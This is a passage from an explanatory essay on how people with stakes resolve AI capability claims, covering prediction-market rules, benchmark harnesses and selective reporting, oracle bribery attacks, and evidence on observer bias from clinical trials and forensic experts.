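# When the People Running AI Capability Tests Have a Stake in the Result

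## What it means to settle a capability claim with a stake in it

A capability claim is a statement that an artificial intelligence (AI) system can do some task to some standard, often by some date, such as "a model will score 80% on test T by 31 December". Investors, regulators and safety researchers act on such claims, and people also bet on them in prediction markets, where traders buy contracts that pay out if a stated event happens. One contract on Polymarket, a blockchain-based market, was to pay out if any of Anthropic's Claude models stood at 55% or more on the official leaderboard of Humanity's Last Exam, a test of expert-level academic questions, by 30 June 2026. Accrue's *Will an Anthropic Claude model score at least 55%* reproduces the contract's rule.

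The resolution of a capability claim is the decision about whether it came true, and the resolver is the person, group or program that makes that decision. The resolver applies the resolution criteria, the written rules for what counts as yes and what counts as no. These rules rarely cover everything, and the choices they leave to the resolver or to whoever runs the test are called discretion. The people who know enough to make those choices very often have a stake, which is anything they gain or lose by the answer.

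### Where the choices lie

Settling a capability claim involves discretion at six points, in this order: wording the question, choosing the model version and the software around it, running the test, grading the answers, choosing which run to report, and ruling on disputes.

Some rules leave more to judgment than others. Under the Polymarket rule, only one leaderboard counts. Manifold, a site where people bet play money, ran a question on the same exam, *What will be the best AI performance on Humanity's Last Exam*. It used the same leaderboard only "if it remains up to date", and otherwise allowed a consensus of reliable sources or of the site's moderators. Someone would then have to judge which sources are reliable. Kalshi, a US exchange, has a contract on which company leads the LiveBench coding ranking. According to a Taiwanese news report, 商傳媒's *AI編碼模型王座爭奪戰 Kalshi與專家對冠軍看法分歧* (2026),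 the contract uses the ranking at 10 am Eastern time on 31 December 2026 and ignores later revisions.

When a bet's criteria are tightly worded, they can differ from what people thought they were betting on. Epoch AI's *We didn't learn much from the IMO* (2025) recounts that experimental models from Google and OpenAI each solved five of the six problems at the 2025 International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the main world contest for school pupils, which was just enough for gold. But Polymarket's question on whether an AI would win gold there depended on two named AI prizes, and Struct's *AI wins math olympiad in 2025* lists late trades of "No" at 99.9 cents on the dollar.

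The next choice is what to test. Developers keep several versions of a model and may enter a different one for a test than the one they sell. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026) describes how Meta submitted a specially tuned Llama 4 Maverick to the LM Arena ranking that differed substantially from the public release. The harness, the software that gives a model its test questions and tools and collects its answers, can also affect the result. In September 2026 the ARC Prize Foundation, which maintains a series of reasoning tests, ran OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games that come without instructions. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* lists results for six levels of reasoning effort, each under two harnesses. Scores ran from 17.5% to 62.7% with the standard harness, where the model carries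 forward only the notes it chooses to keep, and from 96.7% to 99.9% with an adapter that preserved the model's hidden reasoning between moves. A claim of "80% on ARC-AGI-3" therefore fails in every standard run and succeeds in every adapter run. Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*, reported that a later model, GPT-6.2 Astra, reached 100%, again only with the adapter.

Both harnesses are legitimate. The standard one compares models on equal terms, while OpenAI's tests how well one model does with its maker's own equipment. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) makes a reasonable case that the standard harness discarded an earlier model's reasoning after every move, which no customer would do, and that retaining and summarising it raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. ARC Prize replied that common settings keep comparisons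 between companies fair, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*. The foundation now publishes both figures, but if a claim does not specify the harness, whoever settles it has to choose one.

Whoever runs the test also makes many smaller decisions, such as how to word the prompt, which company's servers to use, and whether a dropped connection counts as a wrong answer. Epoch AI's *Why benchmarking is hard* notes that OpenAI once ran only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified, a test of software repair, because of infrastructure trouble. Epoch AI also varied the prompt and the randomness setting for one open model on GPQA-Diamond, a set of 198 science questions. The average score ranged from 74% to 80%, and it varied about as much when nothing changed between runs. A threshold of 80% would be at the edge of that range. A developer who sees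 the questions beforehand can also train on them, so some test makers withhold some questions, called a holdout set, to check the developer's score.

Grading a multiple-choice test is mechanical, but grading a mathematical proof takes judgment. For the IMO result it announced, OpenAI tested its own unreleased model, and three former medallists marked the answers, according to an OpenAI researcher quoted on the programmer Simon Willison's weblog. First Proof (2026), a project that tests AI on research mathematics, had thirty expert reviewers mark anonymised solutions. Removing the names is a form of blinding, which means hiding from a judge the facts that would show which ruling serves which side. But blinding did not settle whether a correct answer also needs adequate citations to count as "solved". GPT-6 Astra answered seven of the ten problems correctly, but the reviewers found adequate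 citations in only four of its ten solutions.

Selective reporting can mislead even when every reported number is true. Suppose a model has a 77% chance of getting each of 198 questions right, independently. A single run then has roughly a 15% chance of reaching 80%, but the chance that at least one of five runs does is about 57%. (Real runs vary a little less, since a model gets some questions right every time.) Selective reporting is a more severe problem in mathematics, because developers announce the problems their models solved without disclosing how many they tried. Adamczewski and Bloom, in *FrontierMath Erdős*, call this "a numerator without a denominator". They fixed a list of 68 open problems and a budget of $300 for each, and reported every result: 3% for GPT-6 Astra and zero for the four other systems.

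Preregistration and the distinction between first-party and third-party scores are both aimed mainly at this kind of selection. Preregistration means publicly recording the hypothesis, the test and the analysis before the results are known. A first-party score is one the model's developer reports, and a third-party score is one someone else produces. The distinction offers less protection than it seems to, since both of Astra's ARC-AGI-3 scores were third-party scores and OpenAI still led its launch with the 99.9%, as The Next Web's *OpenAI's AGI number came from a harness, not the model* points out.

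Finally, someone rules when people disagree. *Mantic Monday*, a column on the blog Astral Codex Ten, explains that a staff member decides on Kalshi, while Polymarket relies on a vote by holders of a digital token. That vote is part of an oracle, the mechanism that supplies a blockchain-based market with the outcome. On Manifold, the question's creator often decides. When ARC Prize changed its scoring rules while one such question was open, the creator chose the new, more generous rules because the original scoring data was not public (Manifold, *When will the first model reach 50% on ARC-AGI-3?*). A language model can also decide, in which case it is called an LLM resolver. *Can LLMs Help Decentralized Dispute Arbitration?* (2026) examines using one for Polymarket.

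Traders challenge only about 1.5% of the answers proposed to Polymarket's oracle, according to *Design and Evaluation of Multi-Agent AI Oracle Systems for Prediction Market Resolution* (2026). A challenge isn't necessarily a sign of foul play. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* (2026) counts 3,323 disputed votes up to June 2026, of which 54% ended in a ruling that it was too early to say.

### Three kinds of stake

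A bet is the clearest kind of stake, and bettors sometimes disclose it. In the comments on the Manifold market *An AI model published prior to the 2025 IMO achieves gold medal*, one trader argued that a claimed gold shouldn't count if the model had extra software around it, then added, "But I am not a disinterested party."

Stakes that come from money or employment are a broader category. They include those of a developer's staff, whose salaries and shares depend on how the product looks, but they can also include those of outside testers. OpenAI funded the mathematics test FrontierMath, for example. ARC Prize takes donations from AI laboratories and says the money does not influence its testing, which may well be true, but it has a stake either way.

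A public prediction puts the predictor's reputation at risk. Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and prominent critic of the AI industry's claims, responded to Astra's result the day it came out. In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra* (Marcus, 2026), he called it "extraordinarily vindicating" for his long campaign in favour of symbolic world models, and denied that it proved the arrival of artificial general intelligence. Both readings suit positions he already held, but both may be correct, and the test's owner agrees that the result doesn't prove general intelligence has arrived. People also don't always defend their predictions. ARC Prize had expected AI to need more actions than humans to learn a new game, and then reported that Astra needed fewer on 96% of levels.

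Any of these stakes can favour a high score or a low one. A company with a model to sell wants a high score, as does a trader holding Yes or a forecaster who predicted fast progress. A trader holding No or a sceptic with a reputation to protect wants a low one. Developers sometimes want low scores too. If a law or a company's own safety policy requires expensive safeguards once a model passes some threshold of dangerous ability, a result just under the threshold saves the company money and time. Sarma and colleagues see a related reluctance among laboratories to measure how far AI has automated their own research, partly because they are concerned about regulators and reputation. The same firm may therefore hope that one model scores high in programming and low in virology.

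### One hundred disputed questions

Resolver bias is the difference between how an interested resolver and a neutral one rule on the same cases. An invented example shows why the cases must be the same.

Take 100 disputed questions. In 60 of them the resolver has a stake. Of those 60, the resolver rules for their own side in 42, or 70%, which looks damning. Now give the same 60 files to a neutral resolver, who finds for that same side in 33. The neutral figure is above half because people tend to bet on, and stake their names on, things they have some reason to believe. The stake accounts for the remaining nine rulings:

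resolver bias = 42/60 − 33/60 = 9/60 = 15 percentage points

Suppose, lastly, that an appeal restores the neutral answer in five of the nine. The final outcome is then different in four questions.

Out of 100 cases, the judge had a conflict of interest in 60 and ruled for their own side in 42. The stake caused that ruling in nine cases and changed the final outcome in four. Critics of the system can accurately cite the 60 or the 42, while its defenders can accurately cite the four.

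Some resolvers lean against their own stake to look fair. If the stake had pushed eleven rulings towards the resolver's side and two away from it, the difference would still be nine, although thirteen rulings had changed. The share of altered outcomes also depends on the denominator. At Polymarket's challenge rate of 1.5%, 100 disputes correspond to about 6,700 proposed answers, and four altered outcomes would be a tiny share of those. That calculation leaves out bias in the wording of the question or the choice of run, which can tilt a result without anyone disputing it.

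One case shows how easily a conflict of interest can be confused with a biased ruling. In 2022 the AI safety researcher Paul Christiano put the chance of an AI winning IMO gold by 2025 at about 8%, while the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky put it at 16% or more. Manifold's *Will an AI get gold on any International Math Olympiad* was to resolve Yes if either man acknowledged that it had happened. Traders with money on the question argued over whether a new model that earned gold on the 2024 problems would count. Christiano told them that he would judge by the 2025 contest alone. This removed one way for the question to resolve Yes, which favoured his own lower forecast. But his original prediction had specified an AI "built before the IMO", and a neutral reader could easily have ruled the same way. (The rules of another Manifold question, *Will an AI win a gold medal on International Math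 Olympiad*, prevented this argument by explicitly excluding earlier contests.) Christiano had a conflict of interest and ruled for his own side, but nothing in the exchange indicates that his stake caused the ruling.

### What different kinds of evidence can show

Researchers have approached these quantities from several directions, and no single method reaches all four.

| Evidence | Conflict existed | Ruled for own side | Stake caused the ruling | Final outcome changed |
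|---|---|---|---|---|
| Theory | No | Predicts when | Predicts when | Predicts when |
| Controlled experiments | Set by design | Yes | Yes, for the people and stakes tested | Only if the design includes an appeal |
| Voting records from markets | Yes, if voters can be matched to their bets | Yes, with the same matching | Rarely | Sometimes, if the votes in question were decisive |
| Self-graded forecasts | Always | Yes | Only if outsiders grade them again | Only if the self-grade was final |
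| First-party and third-party scores for one model | Yes | Suggestive | Only if the test conditions match | Only if a threshold lies between the scores |
| Case reports | Yes | Yes, for that case | Seldom | Sometimes |

Experiments provide the strongest evidence on causation, because the experimenter can give the same file to people with and without a stake. But they are less realistic, since a participant with a few dollars at risk is in a different position from a company with a product launch next week. Case reports describe real situations, but they cannot show how often a stake affects the result, because hardly anyone writes up a conflict of interest that had no effect. Trials of remedies add indirect evidence. If rulings change when judges no longer know whose work they are marking, that knowledge probably caused some of the difference. The cause was not necessarily a stake, though,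 as judges without one also have favourites.

Comparing a developer's benchmark score with an outside tester's is a poor substitute for an experiment on whether a stake biases results, because a difference in harness can also produce a gap. Astra's best scores under the two harnesses differed by 37 points, even though the same organisation ran both tests. If OpenAI had published the higher score and ARC Prize the lower, the gap would have looked like resolver bias, even though the harness explained all of it.

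## Theory: when a stake should change a ruling

A resolver with a stake does not always have a reason to act on it. A false ruling may not change the outcome, and it may cost the resolver more than the stake is worth. An inequality expresses this. Let G be what the resolver gains if the question goes their way, Δp the amount by which a false ruling raises the chance of that, and C the expected penalty, which is the cost of detection multiplied by its probability. A false ruling pays when

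G × Δp > C

*The Oracle Is Not Enough* applies the same condition to people who vote on disputed markets with tokens they can lose. Many people would refuse to lie for profit, so the inequality shows when voters are tempted to lie but not how many do.

### A sole judge and one voter among many

Suppose a judge will receive $1,000 if a question resolves Yes, but the correct answer is No. The judge decides alone, so a false ruling raises the chance of Yes from 0 to 1. If people concluded that the ruling was false, the judge would lose $2,000 of future work. With clear criteria, the chance of that might be 90%, making the expected penalty $1,800, which is more than the $1,000 gain. If the criteria allow several readings, critics can show that the ruling was debatable but not that it was wrong, and the chance of losing the work might be only 20%. The expected penalty is then $400, so the judge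 gains $600 on average by ruling falsely.

If one of 101 voters with equal votes has the same $1,000 stake, that person's vote matters only when the other 100 split evenly. If each of the others independently has a 60% chance of voting correctly, a tie happens about 1% of the time, so a false vote is worth about $10 and a small penalty is enough to deter it. If the question is so unclear that each of the others has only a 50% chance of voting correctly, the chance of a tie rises to 8% and the false vote is worth $80. Vague criteria can therefore increase the temptation to vote falsely as well as reduce the penalty.

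In token votes, however, each token carries one vote. A voter with 21 of the 101 votes, facing 80 others who are each 60% likely to be right, can change the outcome roughly 70% of the time, which is not far from being the sole judge. Saguillo, Ghafouri and colleagues note in *Unravelling the Probabilistic Forest* that concentrated holdings can influence how Polymarket questions resolve. Spreading the votes among many small holders has a drawback too, because they may be cheaper to bribe when they have little to lose from a false result and little influence over it. *SoK* (2024), a survey of attacks on token-governed organisations, makes this point, and *DAO Decentralization* (2023) reaches the same conclusion in a formal model.

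A voting system can raise C by making voters deposit tokens that they lose if they vote falsely. If an attacker needs 65% of the voting tokens to control the result and could gain $650,000, voters must deposit at least $1 million in total for the attacker to risk as much as the attack could earn. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* estimates that in 24 disputed Polymarket markets, the possible gain exceeded the stake needed to control the vote. Such a system also cannot penalize a voter by more than the deposit, as Kleros, a blockchain-based arbitration service, acknowledges. A court can set fines more flexibly.

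No deposit helps if nobody can establish which votes were false. *The Oracle Is Not Enough* concedes that penalties for incorrect votes are "not well-defined" when a question is ambiguous. Freeman, Lahaie and Pennock (2016), in *Crowdsourced Outcome Determination in Prediction Markets*, work out how much more honesty costs when a question is unclear. In their design, arbiters may hold bets on the question they decide. Each $1 contract pays out the fraction of arbiters who answer Yes, so one arbiter among m can change its value by only 1/m of a dollar. Each arbiter also earns a fee, up to a maximum of k, for agreeing with a randomly chosen colleague. If the others are honest, honesty is an arbiter's best choice when

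k ≥ 2n / (mδ)

Here n is the number of contracts the arbiter holds, and δ measures how clear the question is. It is the chance that a colleague sees a Yes when the arbiter has seen a Yes, minus the chance that the colleague sees a Yes when the arbiter has seen a No. δ is close to 1 for a question about who won a basketball final, and lower for one about whether a candidate lied in a televised debate. With 1,000 contracts and ten arbiters, the maximum fee must be at least $200 if δ is 1, and at least $667 if δ is 0.3. Hiring more arbiters doesn't reduce the total bill, because each has less influence but also receives a smaller share of the money. An ordinary yes/no contract is harder to protect, because one arbiter always controls the whole payout at some split of the votes.

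### Schelling-point voting

Penalizing false votes requires a way to identify them. Many blockchain systems use Schelling-point voting, in which voters gain if they agree with the majority and lose if they don't. The economist Thomas Schelling observed that people who cannot communicate often coordinate by picking whatever stands out. Lesaege, George and Ast (2021), in *Kleros Long Paper v2.0.2*, retell his example of having to meet a stranger in New York without an agreed time or place. The most common answer was noon at the information booth in Grand Central Terminal.

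Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the Ethereum blockchain, applied this idea to factual questions in *SchellingCoin* (2014). In the simple version that Lesaege and colleagues describe, everyone votes in secret, and then voters in the majority gain 10% of their coins while those in the minority lose 10%. A voter who expects the others to answer truthfully does best by answering truthfully too. Voters naturally converge on the truth because they can find it independently, whereas they would have to agree on which lie to tell.

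*Accord* (2026) proposes a system of this kind for the Solana blockchain. Voters gain a fixed percentage of their tokens if they match the most common answer and lose the same percentage if they don't, whether or not that answer is correct. Suppose a model passes a threshold only with a harness that a careful reading of the rules excludes. A voter who has read the rules knows that the answer is No, but thinks there is a 70% chance that most voters will go by the headline and vote Yes. With $100 of tokens and a 10% rate, voting Yes earns $4 on average and voting No loses $4. Freeman and colleagues object to majority rewards because arbiters have to predict each other's votes instead of reporting their own opinions.

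Rewarding jurors for voting with the majority can also encourage laziness. In an early Kleros pilot, jurors decided whether submitted pictures showed the "doge" meme, and roughly 70% of all votes were for "not doge". Kleros' *Doges on Trial Part 3* examines whether always voting that way would have been profitable. Kleros argues that appeals make lazy voting less likely. Jurors who vote against the final ruling, after any appeal, lose deposits to those who voted for it, so a lone honest juror in a bad round can collect from all the others. This helps only if a later jury gets the answer right, and the last jury still rules by majority.

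When the answer is a number, voters can also misstate it slightly. Buterin's original design rewarded everyone whose answer fell in the middle half of the submissions, and he warned that voters with a financial stake in a price could all nudge their answers slightly in one direction. A penalty that grows with distance from the median deters large lies but deters small ones much less, as Kleros found when designing votes with numerical outcomes. Buterin suggested defining the number more precisely or including voters with opposing incentives.

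### The P + epsilon attack

*SchellingCoin* also considers a voter with 1% of the votes who announces a false answer and promises a tiny reward to anyone who supports it. In theory everyone should accept, but Buterin dismissed this as absurd in practice, because so many people would have to switch at once. Ten months later, in *The P + epsilon Attack* (2015), he took seriously a stronger version of the bribe, which he credited to Andrew Miller.

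P is the reward for voting with the majority, and epsilon is a small extra amount. Say P is $10, epsilon is $1 and the correct answer is No. The briber makes a binding promise to pay $11 to everyone who votes Yes, but only if No wins.

| | You vote No | You vote Yes, without the bribe | You vote Yes, with the bribe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Most others vote No | $10 | $0 | $11 |
| Most others vote Yes | $0 | $10 | $10 |

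With the bribe on offer, voting Yes earns more however most of the others vote. If all the voters choose Yes for that reason, Yes wins and the briber owes nothing. The voters don't have to believe that the attack will succeed, because the briber bears the risk of failure. Someone with a bet on the question can therefore give a voter without one a stake in a false answer.

Some replies make the attack more expensive. Paul Sztorc, who designed a voting system called Truthcoin, proposed that voters put down large deposits and that those in the minority lose more of their deposit when the vote is closer. If each voter has $1,000 at risk, a promise of $11 is too little, and the briber must credibly offer each voter more than $1,000. Truthcoin also pays honest voters most when their majority is narrow. As Kauri's *On Oracles and Schelling Points* explains, this gives conspirators a reason to promise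 their support and then vote honestly.

Other replies rely on people outside the vote. In his follow-up, *The Subjectivity / Exploitability Tradeoff* (2015), Buterin notes that an 80% majority looks the same in the voting record whether its members were honest or bribed. He proposed letting anyone place a large bet that a result is false, which would split the system into two versions, one for each answer. If users then abandon the version controlled by liars, the liars' tokens lose their value. *Decentralized Common Knowledge Oracles* (2019) describes a design in which truthful reporting is everyone's best choice if the person who asked the question always acts to punish a false answer. Both solutions need somebody who can recognise the truth without the vote, and on an ambiguous question there may be nobody who can.

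A third reply, from *Schelling Coin Bribery Bidding Wars*, a post on an Ethereum research forum, is that whoever stands to lose from a false result can offer counter-bribes. The winner of this contest pays nothing, while the loser may owe money to nearly half the voters, so attacking is dangerous for anyone who doesn't know how rich the opposition is. By this argument, a vote becomes safer as more people have a stake in it. But the side with more capital has the advantage, even if its answer is wrong.

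The attack may matter less in practice than in theory. *Analysing Attacks on Blockchain Systems in a Layer-based Approach* (2024) still classifies it as theoretical, although people did try to bribe jurors in the Kleros pilot. Buterin himself acknowledged that enough voters might be altruistic for such systems to work anyway.

### Bias without dishonesty

The inequality assumes that resolvers know the right answer and choose whether to give it. Many biased resolvers probably believe their own rulings. Motivated reasoning is the tendency to demand less evidence for a welcome conclusion than for an unwelcome one, usually without noticing. A trader who holds Yes may stop at a reading of the rules that supports Yes, but would have reread the rules if that reading had supported No. Penalties do little to prevent this, because people who believe a ruling do not expect a penalty for it. Clear criteria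 still help because they allow fewer readings.

The same habit can bias a test score even if every run is genuine. Suppose a developer accepts any score at or above the model's true level, but treats a lower one as a sign of a bug, reruns the test once and keeps the second score. Half the time, the first score stands and is on average 0.8 standard errors too high. The other half, the second score replaces it and is unbiased. Overall, the reported score is on average 0.4 standard errors too high, which is one point if the standard error is 2.5 points. This bias arises even though it is sensible to check a disappointing result for bugs.

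Deliberately choosing the best run has a larger effect. A standard error of 2.5 points is what a 256-question test gives if the model has an independent 80% chance on each question. The errors then follow a bell curve quite closely. Measure them in standard errors, and let Φ(x) be the chance that one run's error is below x. The highest of five errors is below x only if all five are, which has probability Φ(x)⁵. Differentiating this gives the distribution of the highest error, and its average is

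∫ x · 5φ(x)Φ(x)⁴ dx ≈ 1.16

where φ is the bell curve itself. The best of five independent runs therefore exceeds the true score by 1.16 × 2.5 = 2.9 points on average. For the best of two the excess is 1.4 points, and for the best of twenty it is 4.7. Runs that share some of their error give a smaller excess: about 2.1 points for five runs if half the variance is common to all of them.

A sceptic who reports the worst of five runs will publish a score that is 2.9 points too low. The two sides can therefore publish scores for the same model that differ by almost six points, without either making up a result. Reporting the average of all five runs would remove the bias and cut the standard error to 1.1 points.

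### The case for interested judges

A neutral resolver can still be wrong, because checking a claim takes work and someone with no stake in the answer has little reason to do it. In the model of *The Oracle Is Not Enough*, even a voter with no reason to lie may abstain if the reward doesn't cover the cost of checking. Its simulations assume average costs of $0.20 to $4 per question. Four dollars pays for about 20 minutes of a person's time, which is enough to read a leaderboard but not to rerun a benchmark. *Outsourcing Adjudication to Strategic Jurors* studies how to pay jurors who don't care about the outcome so that they examine the evidence. It proposes rewarding jurors for agreeing with the verdict, which brings back the weaknesses of Schelling-point voting.

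Bettors and developers already have a motive to catch false rulings. A trader who would lose $1,000 through a false ruling will read the rules closely and may pay to challenge the ruling. Developers know which settings their models need, as OpenAI showed when it argued that the ARC-AGI-3 harness was discarding its model's reasoning. An outside tester whose faulty setup lowers a model's score by six points reports a less accurate result than a developer who reports the best of five runs. People who expect to bet or publish again also risk their reputations by ruling falsely, which increases C. But reputation can also encourage false rulings, because admitting to a failed prediction is embarrassing.

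These are better arguments for letting people with a stake gather evidence and raise objections than for letting them rule. Traders on opposite sides can do all the investigating while somebody neutral decides. The benefit also requires an opposing side. When a developer tests its own unreleased model, no opponent has the access needed to find the developer's mistakes.

### What the theory predicts

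If the inequality is roughly right, resolver bias should grow with discretion. People with the same stakes should rule almost neutrally when a question depends on one number from one leaderboard, and less neutrally when they have to decide which sources are reliable or which harness counts. Bias should also grow with the judge's power over the outcome, so sole judges should be more biased than voters with a small share of the vote, and large token holders more biased than small ones. Bias should be largest when a sole judge applies vague criteria. If bias is just as large under mechanical rules, the theory is wrong about its source.

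Small distortions should be more common than outright falsehoods, because they are harder to prove and easier to commit. Changing the penalty should help separate deliberate false rulings from motivated reasoning. Higher penalties should make deliberate false rulings rarer but affect motivated reasoning much less. Motivated reasoning should also appear even when only a public prediction is at stake.

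Selective reporting leads to a more exact prediction. If a developer publishes the best of five runs with a standard error of 2.5 points, an independent rerun under identical conditions should score 2.9 points lower on average, and the gap should be wider on tests with fewer questions.

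## Experiments in which interested and neutral assessors judge the same case

A few clinical trials comparing a new treatment with a standard one have had both blinded and non-blinded assessors judge the same outcome in the same patients, for example whether a wound has healed. The non-blinded assessors know which treatment each patient received and may hope that the new one works, while the blinded assessors don't know. Because the patients are the same, a systematic difference between the two sets of results must come from the assessors or their methods.

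### Trials with two sets of assessors

Asbjørn Hróbjartsson of the Nordic Cochrane Centre and his colleagues collected these trials in three reviews, one for each common type of outcome. Their 2013 review covers measurement scales, such as scores for the severity of an illness. To compare results from different scales, they used the standardised mean difference, which is the gap between the average scores of treated and control patients divided by the standard deviation, a measure of how widely scores vary.

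The review found 24 trials, and 16 of them, with 2,854 patients, had usable data. Blinded assessors put the average benefit of treatment at 0.34 standard deviations. Non-blinded assessors put it 0.23 higher, with a 95% confidence interval (the range of values that fits the data reasonably well) of 0.06 to 0.40. The non-blinded assessors therefore exaggerated the benefit by 68% (0.23/0.34).

That percentage is very uncertain, with an interval from 14% to 230%, and it depends on how well the treatments worked. The same bias of 0.23 standard deviations would exaggerate a large effect of 0.8 by 29% and more than double a small effect of 0.2. The figure in standard deviations is more useful outside medicine. If marks on a rubric have a standard deviation of 12 points, that bias would widen the gap between two competitors by almost three points.

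For outcomes with only two values, such as healed or not healed, Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues, in *Observer bias in randomised clinical trials with binary outcomes* (2012), compared odds ratios. The odds of failure are the number of failures divided by the number of successes, and the odds ratio is the treated patients' odds divided by the control patients' odds. Suppose blinded assessors see 30 failures among 100 treated patients and 40 among 100 controls. The odds ratio is

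(30/70) / (40/60) = 0.64

and any value below 1 favours the treatment. Now suppose non-blinded assessors also see 40 failures among the controls, but only 22 among the treated. Their odds ratio is 0.42. Dividing 0.42 by 0.64 gives a ratio of odds ratios of 0.66. Eight changed verdicts out of 200 have made the treatment look much better.

In 21 real trials with 4,391 patients, the pooled ratio was 0.64 (0.43 to 0.96). As in the invented example, a few verdicts caused the bias, and changing the assessment of a median of 3% of patients would have removed it. In the 12 trials with the necessary data, the two kinds of assessor agreed on a median of 78% of patients. Most of their disagreements apparently cancelled out, and the bias came from a small imbalance in the rest.

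Non-blinded assessors were also more lenient towards both the control and treated groups, so they did not make the new treatment look good by marking down the competing one. Compared with blinded assessors, they recorded 18% fewer failures in the control groups and 35% fewer in the treated groups.

The third type of outcome is the time until something happens, such as a fracture healing or a disease getting worse. These trials report a hazard ratio, which is the rate of the event among treated patients divided by the rate among controls. Hróbjartsson, Thomsen and colleagues (2014), in *Observer bias in randomized clinical trials with time-to-event outcomes*, found no clear bias when they pooled all 11 trials with usable data. The ratio of hazard ratios was 0.88 (0.69 to 1.12). But they considered that average misleading because the trials fell into two groups. In seven trials, non-blinded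 assessors favoured the new treatment, with a ratio of 0.73 (0.57 to 0.93). The other four compared oral and intravenous versions of the same drug for an eye infection, and their non-blinded assessors tended to favour the intravenous version, with a ratio of 1.33 (0.98 to 1.82). This would make sense if doctors trusted the intravenous drug more, but without that explanation there is little reason to separate the two groups, and the pooled result is inconclusive.

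Theory predicts that resolver bias grows with discretion, so it should be largest where the outcome is most subjective. The estimates in both reviews fit this prediction. For binary outcomes, the ratio was 0.55 in trials with clearly subjective outcomes and 0.93 in trials with moderately subjective ones. For scales, the bias was 0.29 standard deviations in the clearly subjective trials and 0.04 in the moderately subjective ones. But there were few moderately subjective trials, and neither review found a statistically significant link between subjectivity and bias. Neither review included trials with fully objective outcomes, such as death from any cause.

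These results are also hard to apply to stakes, because knowing which patients received the new treatment is not the same as wanting it to succeed. As a rough measure of that wish, the reviewers rated how involved each non-blinded assessor was in the trial. They found no significant association between involvement and bias for either scales or binary outcomes. Hróbjartsson and colleagues argue that the average must understate the bias of keen assessors, because some assessors were neutral. That is plausible, although the involvement ratings don't support it. In a newer pool of 43 trials with binary or scale outcomes, the ratio of odds ratios was 0.71 (0.55 to 0.92) overall and 0.57 (0.37 to 0.88) in trials with industry funding, which hints that money matters.

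The two sets of assessors often differed in ways other than blinding. In one trial of a cosmetic filler, a clinician inspected the patients' faces in person while three blinded evaluators looked at photographs. Every trial in the binary review had at least one problem of this sort. One trial in the review of scales had none, and its bias of 0.22 standard deviations was almost exactly the average. But that single trial can't prove much, because its interval ran from 0.61 towards the new treatment to 0.16 against it.

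### Why comparisons between trials disagree

Moustgaard, Clayton and colleagues (2020), in *Impact of blinding on estimated treatment effects in randomised clinical trials*, looked for the same bias in a much larger body of evidence and did not find it. They used 142 meta-analyses, each pooling several trials on one medical question, with 1,153 trials in total. They compared blinded and non-blinded trials within each meta-analysis, then averaged the differences. For assessor blinding, they used 46 meta-analyses of subjective outcomes, containing 397 trials. The ratio of odds ratios was 1.01 (0.86 to 1.18), where 1 means no difference. Outcomes that were more subjective didn't show more bias either. The result surprised the researchers, who included Hróbjartsson and two of his co-authors on the earlier reviews.

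This method compares different trials with different patients, so other differences between the trials can hide a bias. Suppose that tightly controlled trials of a drug blind their assessors and find an odds ratio of 0.70. Looser trials of the same drug, in which patients often skip doses, would find 0.80 if their assessors were blinded. But their assessors aren't blinded, and their hopes bias the odds ratio by a factor of 0.875. The looser trials therefore also report 0.70 (0.80 × 0.875), and the comparison shows no bias. Moustgaard and colleagues acknowledge this possibility, although they generally expect other flaws in non-blinded trials to exaggerate the apparent effect of blinding. When they adjusted separately for several such flaws, the result hardly changed.

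Some trials may also have been in the wrong group. If a report didn't mention blinding, the researchers usually counted the trial as non-blinded. Yet *Blinded Outcome Assessment Was Infrequently Used and Poorly Reported in Open Trials* (Kahan, Rehal and Cro, 2015) examined 125 trials from leading journals in which some participants or staff knew the treatment and somebody had to assess the outcome, and found that 51% of the reports didn't say whether the assessors were blinded. Mislabelling makes the two groups look more alike. If a fifth of the trials in each group had the wrong label, a true ratio of 0.64 would appear as about 0.77. So mislabelling could explain part of the disagreement, but it would take an implausible number of errors to explain all of it.

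The choice of trials may also matter. Meta-analysts may be more willing to combine blinded and non-blinded trials when the results look similar, which would make blinding seem unimportant. Trials with two sets of assessors could instead overstate the importance of blinding, if investigators use two sets mainly where they fear bias.

Other reviews are inconclusive. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* pooled four comparisons between trials and found a ratio of 1.01 (0.90 to 1.13), but these comparisons mixed subjective outcomes with objective ones, which leave assessors little room for bias. In *The impact of blinding on trial results*, Pitre, Kirsh and colleagues (2023) pooled twelve comparisons between trials and found a ratio of 0.82 (0.71 to 0.96). They rated the certainty of this evidence as low because few of the studies had adjusted for other flaws in the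 trials. Comparisons within trials gave a ratio of 0.86 (0.81 to 0.92), and they rated the certainty of that evidence as moderate.

The two kinds of evidence are more compatible than they look, because a ratio of about 0.9 lies within the interval of Moustgaard and colleagues and those of both reviews that pooled binary outcomes within trials. Comparisons within trials are better evidence that knowing the treatment changes assessors' rulings, because the assessors judge the same patients. The size of the bias is much less certain, and in an ordinary trial it may be nearer 10% than 36%.

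### Forensic experts who believe they work for one side

In American courts, the prosecution and the defence can each hire a psychologist to assess how dangerous an offender is. Many of these psychologists use the PCL-R, a checklist for psychopathy with a maximum score of 40. According to Palo Alto University, a study of real trials found that opposing experts agreed poorly when they scored the same offenders. The intraclass correlation, which is 1 when scorers agree perfectly, was only 0.39, and the differences consistently favoured the side that had hired the expert. But lawyers look for experts who are likely to support them, as the Association for Psychological Science's *Predicting Sexual Crime* points out, so the experts might have given the same scores whichever side had hired them.

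Daniel Murrie of the University of Virginia, Marcus Boccaccini of Sam Houston State University and their colleagues ruled out that explanation by assigning experts to sides at random. For their paper *Are Forensic Experts Biased by the Side That Retained Them?* (2013), they paid 108 forensic psychologists and psychiatrists to score the same case files. According to Pacific Standard's *Bias in the Court*, each expert received $400 and talked for 15 minutes with a retired lawyer, who told half of them that he or she represented the prosecution and the rest the defence. The lawyer also hinted at more work if the consultation went well, according to *Psychologists' scoring of forensic tools* (2013). The researchers discarded data from four participants who became suspicious.

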